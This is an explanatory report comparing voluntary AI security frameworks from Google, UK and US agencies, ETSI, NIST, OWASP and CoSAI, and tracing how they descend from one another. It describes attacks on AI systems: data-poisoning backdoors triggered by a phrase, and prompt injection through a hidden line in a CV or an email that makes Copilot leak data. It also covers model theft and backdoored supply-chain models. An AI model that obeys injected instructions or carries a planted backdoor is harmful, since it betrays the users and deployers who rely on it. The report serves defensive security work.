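# Voluntary AI security frameworks: what they share and how they differ

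## What is an AI security framework, and why does AI need its own?

An AI security framework is a published set of practices for protecting AI models, their data and the systems around them from attack, theft and misuse. Cybersecurity agencies, standards bodies and technology firms have issued such frameworks since 2023. Some give general advice and others set numbered requirements, but nearly all are voluntary, meaning no law by itself requires organisations to follow them. A typical user would be a company that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's language model and wants to know how an attacker might abuse it.

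AI security differs from AI safety mainly in that it involves an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for resilience against deliberate attack. By these definitions, a self-driving car that is safe under ordinary conditions is still insecure if someone can hack it remotely. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, however, counts malicious use as a safety matter.

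### The attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from NIST, the US standards agency, sorts the known attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants and what the attacker can control (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An attacker who can edit training data has different options from one who can only type questions into a chat window.

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Developers of large models scrape much of their text from the public web, sometimes from a published list of addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested. They trained 72 models, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters,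 with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A hundred were too few, but models trained with 250 wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced nonsense. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the biggest models the hardest to poison.

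Gibberish is mild sabotage, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models, so more evidence is needed before applying the figure of 250 to them. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a trigger brings out). But when the researchers poisoned the later fine-tuning stage to make a model comply with harmful requests, which is closer to what a real attacker would want, the outcome again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

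Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, such as someone who tells a support chatbot to disregard its guidelines and hand over internal data. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in material that the model will process. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who, without touching the recruiter's system, hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a mid-2025 exploit against Microsoft Copilot in which an email containing engineered prompts could make the assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

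Attackers can also craft inputs that cause errors, which NIST calls evasion. Small alterations to an image have led vision models to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Much of the research on evasion uses heavy mathematical optimisation, but real attackers seem to manage without it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, in which attackers had used fairly simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring the images.

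Extraction attacks steal training data or the model itself. Researchers recovered training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by feeding it many different openings and working out which continuations it had memorised. An attacker can also query a model through its public interface and use the answers to infer details of its architecture or its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A more direct method is to break in and copy the weights, which gives the attacker the whole model.

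Few developers build everything themselves, so attackers can also get in through a compromised third-party component. An attacker can offer a pre-trained model with a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived both fine-tuning by the next user and additional safety training. A model file can also carry ordinary malicious code. *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (the "Joint Guidelines"), published in November 2023 by the NCSC, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, therefore advises developers to scan and isolate any imported model and treat it as untrusted code.

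### Why ordinary software security does not cover them

Much of ordinary security still applies to AI. AI systems run on servers and depend on software libraries, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on those platforms to existing cybersecurity catalogues. The remaining problems come from how the models themselves work.

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and a flaw is usually a mistake in the code that a programmer can correct. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data. If it misreads an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign, there is no faulty rule in the code to correct, and anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour. Mathematicians can prove some cryptographic algorithms secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they appear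 to work in practice, and many have later failed. One team that Vassilev and colleagues cite circumvented 13 of them by designing attacks to fit the defence.

Prompt injection is the clearest case because it closely resembles SQL injection, which software engineers know how to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping commands separate from data. Commands and data can't be separated this way in a language model, because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a retrieved web page all go in as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole stream.

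Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C agrees that the two are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent cure, and there may never be one. Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to give priority to its instructions or by marking off the untrusted text. Blocking known attack phrases helps less, since an attacker can reword them endlessly. The evidence so far supports David C's pessimism. Chhabra and colleagues report that attackers who adapted their methods succeeded 50% of the time against eight defences built specifically for indirect injection.

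Poisoning is hard to detect in time. A tester who does not know the trigger sees a model that behaves normally, and the bad documents may be very difficult to find in a huge training set. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, states that discovery is "likely to occur after training (if at all)". ETSI therefore requires developers to document where their public training data came from, and recommends that they record at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports a poisoned page, the developer can use these records to check whether it went into the training set, although they would not have kept it out.

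People disagree about how separate AI security is from cybersecurity. ETSI classes it as a subset of cybersecurity, as does the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), or UK Code, from which the ETSI standard was developed. The government asks readers to treat the UK Code as an addendum to its code for software in general. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider AI security more than an extension of cybersecurity. They include the use of AI for cyber defence and the containment of AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools, with limited human direction) that might turn malicious. Several of them disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, and a broader definition of the field would give those firms a larger market. But they also want the field to build on existing security practice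 and develop new methods only where AI requires them, which is roughly what the official frameworks do.

### Lifecycle, secure by design and least privilege

The frameworks tend to arrange their advice by lifecycle because an attack at one point in a system's life may do its damage at another, as poisoning does. The UK Code and EN 304 223 use five phases. In design, an organisation decides whether it needs AI for the task and works out who might attack the system. In development, it protects data, models and suppliers' components, and carries out testing. In deployment, it mainly tells users what they need to know. In maintenance, it provides security updates and watches for odd behaviour. At end of life, it disposes of data and models securely, because security problems can pass from an old system to a new one that reuses its parts. The UK government acknowledges that international frameworks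 do not define the lifecycle consistently, and the Joint Guidelines have only four phases, with none for end of life.

Secure by design is the principle that a product's maker should build in security and take responsibility for its customers' security, instead of leaving customers to protect themselves. The argument for it is stronger with AI than with most software, because a company that rents a language model for its chatbot cannot inspect the training data and probably could not evaluate it anyway. NCSC and CISA therefore want the provider of an AI component to take responsibility for security further down the supply chain by putting protections in the model or system where possible, making the most secure setting the default, warning users about remaining risks, and advising them on how to use the component securely. They also want company leaders to treat secure design as a top business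 priority. They acknowledge that it takes significant resources throughout a system's life, but argue that it avoids costly redesigns later.

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security: give each person or program only the access that its task requires. ETSI's standard explicitly applies the rule to the separate environments in which developers build and tune models. It also limits the AI system's own permissions on other systems to those its function needs. The rule matters more for AI if nobody can reliably stop a model from following planted instructions, because the next best thing is to limit what the model can do when it follows them. David C relays a simple version from an online discussion, in which a model that processes text from an outside party drops to that party's level of privilege. A company would not let a stranger who emails it operate its internal tools, so a model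 reading that stranger's email should not have those tools either.

### Kinds of document, and what "voluntary" means for each

The frameworks come in several forms, and "voluntary" means something a little different in each.

The loosest kind of framework is a ranked list of risks. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a well-known list for applications built on language models, with prompt injection at the top. Such a list helps developers decide where to look first, but it sets no standard for them to meet.

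A control catalogue is much longer. It lists many controls, which are specific measures that reduce a security risk, such as restricting access or checking inputs. A security team can compare the list with what it already does. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a catalogue for AI. Teams choose whether to use a catalogue and decide which of its controls fit their system.

Guidelines, such as the Joint Guidelines, describe good practice in prose and leave the reader to judge what applies. NCSC and CISA acknowledge that not every guideline will suit every organisation. They offer the text "as is" and accept no liability for harm from its use except where the law requires it. Vassilev and colleagues go further in a footnote to their NIST guidance, explaining that it has no force of law, that firms are not legally required to follow it, and that following it is not a legal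 defence.

A code of practice looks stricter. Most of the UK Code's numbered provisions use the verb "shall"; for example, developers "shall" document and keep an audit trail of their systems. The UK government defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code" and "should" as a recommendation. An organisation is free to ignore the Code, but it cannot honestly claim to follow it if it skips a "shall" provision. It has some leeway with the "should" provisions.

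A technical standard uses the same verbs under a standards body's formal drafting rules, and official procedures govern its adoption. National standards bodies in Europe must publish or endorse EN 304 223 by 30 September 2026 and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. That duty does not apply to the companies that build AI. The Estonian body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" in the field for related directives or regulations. A customer can still write the standard into a contract, or a legislature can refer to it in a statute, but the obligation then comes from the contract or statute.

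## Who wrote the main frameworks, and how are they related?

Government agencies, standards bodies and technology companies have written AI security frameworks, often with help from the same few organisations. The best-documented series starts with government guidelines from 2023 and continues through the UK Code to the European standard EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted in December 2025. A Google framework published slightly before the guidelines also contributed to it. Most other frameworks belong to separate families but share authors and sources with this series.

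### From SAIF to the UK Code

Google released its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) on 8 June 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) covered the release the same day and quoted two Google security executives, Royal Hansen and Phil Venables. Their short announcement set out six broad elements, such as bringing AI into a company's existing threat monitoring, with a paragraph on each and no numbered requirements.

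Google's *Why SAIF?* explains that SAIF grew out of the framework Google uses to secure its own AI and is meant for any organisation that creates AI models, products or features. Google later added a Risk Map. According to Google Cloud, the map divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, shows where 15 common risks occur, and matches each risk to controls.

The Joint Guidelines followed in November 2023, under the names of 23 agencies from 18 countries. (The UK government's count of 19 "international partners" seems to leave out the NCSC and the three US agencies.) NCSC and CISA thank 17 organisations that contributed. Eleven are companies or parts of companies, including Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, and the others are research bodies such as RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. The guidelines are mainly for providers of AI systems,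 including firms that build on a model someone else hosts. CISA adds that they apply to all types of AI system, not only the most advanced models.

SAIF came before the Joint Guidelines, but the guidelines do not cite it. NCSC and CISA aligned their text with older advice on ordinary software: the NCSC's guidance on secure development, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, and the secure-by-design principles the agencies had already published. If SAIF influenced the guidelines, it probably did so through Google's contributors.

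The link from the Joint Guidelines to the UK Code is much firmer. The UK government states that the Code builds on the Guidelines, and five of the Code's 13 principles take their headings from them word for word, including "Secure your supply chain" and "Document your data, models and prompts". The government consulted on a draft from May to August 2024. NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* records 12 workshops and 123 responses, with 80% of respondents in favour of the proposed approach, 11% against and 9% unsure. The government then added a principle on disposing of old systems and revised the groups to which the Code assigns duties.

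Respondents mostly wanted more help putting the Code into practice, so the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos. He is a security architect at the software firm Kainos and co-leads the OWASP project that ranks the risks of language-model applications. The Code's landing page, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), names him and notes that officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft. The government published the Code and the guide on 31 January 2025.

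### From the UK Code to EN 304 223

The government always intended to take the Code to ETSI. In April 2025 ETSI published a version of the Code as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It also turned the implementation guide into a technical report, TR 104 128.

A technical specification has less standing than a European standard. *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a blog post by Hall, a DSIT official, describes how a specification becomes a standard. National standards organisations, such as the British Standards Institution, gather comments from interested parties and vote on the text. For EN 304 223, this took from 8 September to 8 December 2025. ETSI adopted the standard that day and announced it on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026).

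Most provisions in the ETSI standard match the UK Code word for word, apart from small corrections such as "can" in place of "may". ETSI widened the definition of a System Operator to include whoever maintains an AI system, and noted which of the standard's roles can correspond to roles in the EU's AI Act. It also dropped the Code's table of example organisations and changed "UK consumers" to "consumers".

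ETSI refers readers of the standard to TS 104 216 for a way to check whether a system conforms. The UK government was still "working to produce" that document on 10 June 2026, according to a written answer published by UK Parliament (2026). ETSI also planned a report, TR 104 159, on applying the standard to generative AI. Its proposed subjects include deepfakes, misinformation and copyright, which go well beyond protecting AI systems from attack.

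The UK government promised in January 2025 to update the Code and its guide to mirror the ETSI versions, but it does not appear to have done so. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), a notice from the UK technology trade association techUK, told members in January 2026 that the update would come "soon". In May, DSIT's page for the Code still showed no changes since publication. The June answer to Parliament described the standard as building on the Code but did not mention revising the Code to match. In July the government moved its cyber security team to another department, and the contents list of DSIT's September newsletter, *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), has no entry for a revised Code.

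The delay probably makes little practical difference, because an organisation that follows one text will follow nearly all of the other. It matters more for contracts, which should name the document and version.

### The other government families

NIST has the largest collection. Its AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, is for any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI, and it treats security as one concern among several, alongside matters such as fairness and privacy. Three narrower publications are closer to the subject of AI security:

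- *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A) extends NIST's software development framework to the makers of AI models. It therefore shares an ancestor with the Joint Guidelines.
- *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the report by Vassilev and colleagues, gives attacks and defences a common vocabulary. It does not tell an organisation which defences to adopt.
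- The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers attacks on AI systems, the use of AI in defence, and attackers who use AI themselves.

NIST has also been developing control overlays, which adapt its long catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, such as running a single agent or several together. Security teams that already use the catalogue would not need a new one. The risk framework, SP 800-218A and the attack report are final. The Cyber AI Profile came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025, and the overlays began with a concept paper in August 2025, so neither text is final.

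The US National Security Agency (NSA) led two shorter guides with agencies from allied countries. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) is for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. *AI Data Security* (May 2025) covers the data used to train and operate AI, including how to verify where that data came from. All the agencies behind these two guides had already endorsed the Joint Guidelines.

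The same is true of the agencies behind several national publications. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, with a longer companion guide of practical measures for system owners. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published recommendations for generative AI systems in April 2024. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell*, an introduction to attacks and defences, before the Joint Guidelines, which list it as further reading. The Joint Guidelines also list a 2023 framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which guides national authorities and others through securing AI in layers, starting with ordinary cybersecurity.

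China's national framework comes from outside this group, and no Chinese agency took part in the Joint Guidelines. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the framework is broader than most of the Western documents. It covers attacks on models, harmful content and wider social risks.

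### Industry bodies and companies

OWASP publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks. It also runs the AI Exchange, a larger collection of threats and controls that is continually edited and has no single edition to adopt.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, first released in July 2025, is a catalogue of 243 control objectives in 18 areas. The alliance built it on an older matrix for cloud computing, so its most likely readers are cloud providers, their customers and the auditors who assess them.

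The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that Google helped found and the standards consortium OASIS Open hosts. Two Google security executives announced it on 18 July 2024 and presented it as the forum that would put SAIF into practice (Adkins and Venables, 2024, *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*). In September 2025, Google gave CoSAI data from SAIF, including the Risk Map (OASIS Open, 2025, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*). CoSAI now maintains and expands its own version of the map, while Google continues to publish SAIF under its own name.

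By then CoSAI had more than 40 industry partners. Its news list shows that in February 2026 Meta joined as a leading sponsor and Cisco donated Project CodeGuard, a project for securing AI-generated code. CoSAI has also issued guidance, including work on signing machine-learning files, so that recipients can check who made them, and on securing MCP, a protocol that connects models to outside tools (CoSAI, 2026). *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Stout, Awofodu and Lawson, 2026) sets out how to divide security duties among the organisations involved in an AI system. CoSAI's board approved version 1.0 for publication in May 2026, outside OASIS's formal standards track and with a disclaimer that the framework does not necessarily represent every member's views.

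Other large companies publish frameworks mostly for their own staff or customers. Amazon's guide to adopting AI on its cloud service covers security along with business planning and staff skills. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard began as internal rules for its product teams. Cisco's Responsible AI Framework describes how the company governs its own AI. These are less suitable than SAIF as general security guidance, but the official documents still cite them.

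| Document | Issuer | Main readers | Version and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | Google | Organisations that build or use AI | June 2023, with later additions |
| Joint Guidelines | NCSC and CISA, with 21 partner agencies | Providers of AI systems | Final, November 2023 |
| UK Code | UK government | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | January 2025; no sign of the planned update by September 2026 |
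| TS 104 223 | ETSI | As for the UK Code | April 2025; now EN 304 223 |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | As for the UK Code | V2.1.1, adopted 8 December 2025 |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Any organisation involved with AI | 1.0, final, January 2023 |
| SP 800-218A | NIST | Makers of AI models and systems | Final, July 2024 |
| Adversarial Machine Learning | NIST | Security specialists and standards writers | Final, 2025 edition |
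| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | Security managers | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Control overlays for AI | NIST | Security teams | Concept paper, August 2025 |
| Deploying AI Systems Securely | NSA and partners | Organisations running AI built by others | Final, April 2024 |
| AI Data Security | NSA and partners | Organisations that train or run AI | Final, May 2025 |
| Guidelines on Securing AI Systems | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | System owners | October 2024 |
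| Recommendations for generative AI | ANSSI, France | Organisations adopting generative AI | April 2024 |
| AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell | BSI, Germany | Developers new to AI attacks | 2023 |
| Multilayer Framework for AI | ENISA | National authorities, AI organisations | 2023 |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | Application developers | 2025 edition |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | Cloud providers, customers, auditors | First released July 2025 |
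| AI Shared Responsibility Framework | CoSAI (Stout and colleagues) | Organisations buying or supplying AI | 1.0, May 2026 |
| Cloud Adoption Framework for AI | Amazon | Its cloud customers | 2024 edition, as cited by ETSI |
| Responsible AI Standard | Microsoft | Its own product teams | Version 2, June 2022 |
| Responsible AI Framework | Cisco | Its own staff, customers | 2024 edition, as cited by ETSI |
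| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260, China | Developers, service providers, users | 2.0, September 2025 |

### Why their agreement is weak evidence

Some of the same companies were involved in several of these frameworks, so advice that appears in many of them is weaker evidence that the advice is right than if separate groups had reached it independently. Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the Joint Guidelines and then became founding sponsors of CoSAI. When Google launched SAIF, it was also helping to develop NIST's risk framework and an international AI management standard, and it described both as consistent with SAIF.

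Citations also link the documents. ETSI lists related publications at the head of most principles in EN 304 223. The OWASP AI Exchange appears under ten of the 13 principles, the Joint Guidelines under seven, Cisco's framework under five, SAIF under three and Amazon's guide under two. The UK Code also cites Microsoft and Deloitte, which ETSI left out. These citations mark related documents and don't prove that anyone copied from them. The lists do show where the drafters looked, but they can include outdated material. ETSI cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack report, which NIST had replaced before the standard was adopted.

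Suppose, for illustration, that an expert recommends a useful security measure 80% of the time and a useless one 20% of the time. One recommendation multiplies the odds that the measure is useful by four. Three independent experts recommending it would multiply the odds by 64, but if two of them simply repeat the first, the odds still go up only by a factor of four. The frameworks are neither fully independent nor pure copies of one another, and nobody has measured how independent they are.

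Input sanitisation, which means cleaning data before a system uses it, is a good example. In 2023 Google suggested that organisations could adapt defences against SQL injection, including sanitisation, to help with prompt injection. NCSC and CISA then advised "checks and sanitisation of data and inputs" in the Joint Guidelines. The UK Code took that phrase, with small changes, and made it a requirement, and ETSI took the requirement from the Code for EN 304 223. Google's suggestion relied on the comparison with SQL injection that David C later called dangerous. Sanitisation can still be worthwhile, particularly for training data, but its appearance in four documents is very weak evidence that it stops prompt injection.

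This borrowing can be reasonably defended. Few people had worked on attacks against large AI systems in 2023, and many of them worked for the companies that built those systems, so it would have been strange to leave them out. The security agencies could remove advice they thought was wrong, and some probably knew of attacks that the companies did not. Later drafts also went through a public consultation and a vote by national standards bodies. All of this makes obvious mistakes less likely, but the consultation figures measure support for the proposals, not whether they stop attacks. Advice that began inside Google may also suit a company with Google's staff and budget better than a small firm.

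The overlap will probably grow. In April 2026 OWASP, NIST, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance and three other organisations formed MOSAIC, a group to coordinate their guidance. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) explains that security staff were finding different definitions of "AI risk" in different frameworks. The members intend to agree on basic terms and share their publication plans. Rob van der Veer, one of the people behind the effort, founded the OWASP AI Exchange and co-edits the security standard for the EU AI Act.

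The SANS Institute blames conflicting guidance for security incidents, but the figure it cites concerns a different problem, since it shows that 27% of organisations report breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills. Common definitions should still make the frameworks easier to use, though they will also make it harder to treat future agreement between the frameworks as independent.

The Chinese framework is a somewhat better check because TC260, which wrote it, was not part of this group. TC260 also warns of poisoned training data, adversarial attacks, stolen models and compromised suppliers. This agreement supports the Western agencies' view of the threats, but the support is weaker than it might be because Chinese specialists read much of the same published research. The agreement gives far less support to any particular defence, which has to be tested against real attacks.

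## What do all the frameworks ask for?

The main AI security frameworks share ten core practices: training staff, modelling threats, keeping an inventory, securing the supply chain, documenting data sources, limiting permissions, testing before release, monitoring, updating, and planning for incidents. Security teams did all of these in some form before AI. Most of the new advice is about extending them to models, training data and prompts.

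EN 304 223 is a convenient yardstick because its 13 principles take in all ten practices. The table compares it with four other documents:

- The Joint Guidelines, which contain 17 guidelines.
- SAIF, which now has 24 controls. Curry and Beanish, in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, go through them one by one for Google's customers.
- SP 800-218A, NIST's adaptation of its software development framework to AI. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, divide the work into 48 tasks and leave out the running of AI systems. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the agency's new name for its Cyber AI Profile, deals with use as well as development, but it was still a draft in November 2026.
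- The AI Controls Matrix. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, reports that the Cloud Security Alliance has enlarged it from 243 control objectives to 247, in the same 18 domains.

The table gives only the most relevant domain for the matrix. An entry in any column means that the document covers the subject, though often in less detail than EN 304 223.

| EN 304 223 principle | Joint Guidelines | SAIF | SP 800-218A | AI Controls Matrix |
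|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of threats | Staff awareness | Internal policies and education | Role-based training | Human resources |
| 2. Design for security | Secure design; choice of model | Secure-by-default tools; agent permissions | Security requirements; design review | Application and interface security |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Threat modelling | Risk governance | Risk modelling | Threat and vulnerability management |
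| 4. Enable human responsibility | Brief mention of oversight | User approval of agents' actions | Optional human review of some decisions | Governance, risk and compliance |
| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Asset tracking; model protection | Inventory, access and integrity controls | Protection of code, data and weights | Data security and privacy; model security |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Secure infrastructure; incident procedures | Access management; incident response | Separate, protected development environments | Infrastructure security; identity and access management |
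| 7. Secure the supply chain | Supplier checks | Secure-by-default tools; integrity controls | Checks on acquired components | Supply chain management |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Documentation, including data sources | Inventory and tracking | Records of where data and models came from | Data security and privacy |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Security evaluation before release | Red teaming; adversarial testing | Code and model testing | Threat and vulnerability management |
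| 10. Communicate with users | Guidance on safe use | User transparency; user policies | Notice of limitations and how to report problems | Supply chain management, transparency and accountability |
| 11. Provide updates | Automatic, tested updates | Vulnerability management | Fixes, rollback and retesting | Threat and vulnerability management |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | Monitoring of behaviour and inputs | Threat detection; agent observability | Logging and analysis of inputs and outputs | Logging and monitoring |
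| 13. Dispose of data and models | Brief mention of decommissioning | None | Criteria for when to stop using a model | Data security and privacy |

The rows on human responsibility and disposal contain the least. Limiting permissions and planning for incidents are part of the shared core, but they don't have their own principles because ETSI puts them under design and infrastructure.

Some of this agreement is deliberate. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* describes how officials mapped recommendations from industry and other governments while drafting the Code that became EN 304 223. The table also makes the other frameworks look more alike than they are, because it compares them against that standard and omits anything the standard doesn't cover. For example, it leaves out the Joint Guidelines' advice on technical debt (engineering shortcuts that cause trouble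 later) and SAIF's control for privacy-enhancing technologies.

### Training, threat modelling and inventories

EN 304 223 asks organisations to add AI to their existing security training, fit the training to each person's job, teach developers secure coding for AI, and keep all staff aware of new threats. This should help against attacks that succeed because someone does not recognise a risk. For example, a data scientist may open a downloaded pre-trained model without realising that the file can run code, which is presumably why NCSC and CISA mention data scientists alongside developers. Training helps less when the attack is invisible, such as an instruction hidden in a CV, which a recruiter will still miss after learning all about prompt injection.

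Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what they could damage. A company with a customer-service chatbot might worry about a customer who wants to see someone else's orders, and about a stranger who plants instructions in the product reviews that the bot reads. For each threat, the company notes what the bot can access and chooses a control. This helps the company spend its money on defences against attacks that are relevant to its system. ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to repeat the exercise whenever they introduce or change a setting.

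ETSI's provision on threat modelling gives the examples of data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). Prompt injection appears only in the standard's introduction, so a chatbot company that worked from the examples alone could overlook it, even though it is at the top of OWASP's list. Booth and colleagues give a broader set of examples, including unwanted content in inputs, theft of weights, and prompts designed to make a service unavailable.

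One ETSI provision requires developers to manage the extra risk from model features that their application doesn't need. For example, if an application only needs text but its model also accepts images, an attacker could hide instructions in a picture. Switching off image input prevents this with almost no downside.

An inventory records which models, datasets, prompts and other assets an organisation has and how they connect. NCSC and CISA include user feedback and logs among these assets, and advise treating logs as sensitive. An inventory helps against theft and tampering because a company that has forgotten about an old copy of its model weights probably isn't guarding it. It also saves time after a warning about a faulty component, since the company can look up which systems contain it.

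Prompts are the least familiar item on the list. A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to a model, and anyone who edits it can change what the model does without touching the code. ETSI therefore recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to it. If a support bot starts offering refunds to everyone, the developer can check the log to see whether someone recently changed its instructions.

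### Checking models from outside

To secure its supply chain, an organisation starts by checking the supplier's security, looking for documentation, and scanning and testing the component before bringing it in. ETSI requires a System Operator that picks a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the choice in writing, for example by explaining that there was no other supplier. ETSI also requires Developers and System Operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, instead of relying on the publisher's results. NCSC and CISA add that organisations should be ready to switch to an alternative for critical systems if a supplier doesn't meet security requirements.

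These steps are meant to counter attacks that arrive through a third party, such as a model with a backdoor or a model file that contains malicious code. Scanning is better suited to finding malicious code than backdoors, because malicious code often has recognisable features, while a backdoor is a pattern in the weights that looks much like everything else the model has learned.

Cryptographic hashes help customers check that the file they receive is the one the developer released. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing one of the billions of numbers in a model file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file that produces the same string as the original.

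Suppose a developer trains a model, computes the hash of the weights file and publishes it on its website. An attacker breaks into a file-sharing service that hosts the model and replaces the file with a version that contains a backdoor. A customer then downloads that version. The two models may give the same answers to every ordinary question, so normal testing would not tell them apart. But the customer computes the hash of the downloaded file, finds that it differs from the published one and rejects the file. This check takes minutes and requires no understanding of the model.

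Checking a file against its published hash works only if the attacker can't also change the hash. If the hash sits next to the file on the compromised service, the attacker can replace both. A digital signature prevents this. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and the customer verifies the signature with the matching public key, obtained from a source it trusts. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for the altered file. The private key then becomes the weak point, which is why NCSC and CISA stress good key management.

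The choice of hash matters too. Curry and Beanish mention that Google's customers can check uploads with MD5 or CRC32C. Both catch files damaged in transit, but neither is a good defence against sabotage. CRC32C is an error-checking code that an attacker can easily match, and researchers know how to make pairs of different files with the same MD5 value. A developer worried about a deliberate swap should use SHA-256 or an equally strong hash.

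A hash cannot reveal that a model was already compromised when the developer hashed it. Suppose an attacker gets poisoned documents into the training data, and training produces weights with a backdoor. If the developer unknowingly hashes those weights and publishes the hash, the customer's hash will match it, because the customer received the same file the developer released.

Hashing earlier helps a little, because it leaves an intruder less time to alter the file first. NCSC and CISA advise developers to compute hashes as soon as training ends, and to hash datasets and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) too. A dataset hash can reveal tampering between collection and training. But if the web page was already poisoned when the developer copied it, the dataset hash will also match.

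OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes CoSAI's three-stage plan to make signatures more useful. Organisations first sign individual files, then link the signatures so that others can trace a model back to what went into it, and finally add structured statements about the model that software can check against company policy. If someone discovered a backdoor in a popular base model, companies could use the linked signatures to find out which of their own models descend from it, though the signatures would not detect the backdoor itself.

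### Tracing a poisoned web page

Once poisoned data has entered a training set, the most useful measure in the frameworks is ETSI's recommendation to keep a record of where the data came from and when it was collected.

1. On 3 March and again on 20 June, a developer's crawler (a program that downloads web pages) copies a page about bicycle repair. The developer records the address and time on both occasions.
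2. The site's owner lets the domain lapse. On 10 June an attacker buys it and adds text designed to plant a backdoor. The hosting company removes the page on 2 August.
3. In September a researcher publishes the address, the dates and the trigger phrase.
4. The developer searches its records for the address and finds both copies. It collected the March copy before the attacker owned the site, so that one is probably clean. The June copy falls within the dangerous period.
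5. The developer also kept notes on how it used the data, as ETSI requires. They show that the June copy went into the newer of its two models. It tests that model with the trigger and decides whether to restrict it, return to the older one or retrain.

The developer needs the address to find the page. It also needs the time, because otherwise it would have to suspect both copies and both models. Without any records, it might have had to search the whole training set for the reported text, which would have been impossible if it had thrown the data away. Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider storing training data securely for later reference, and note that being able to review it can help identify the cause of a vulnerability.

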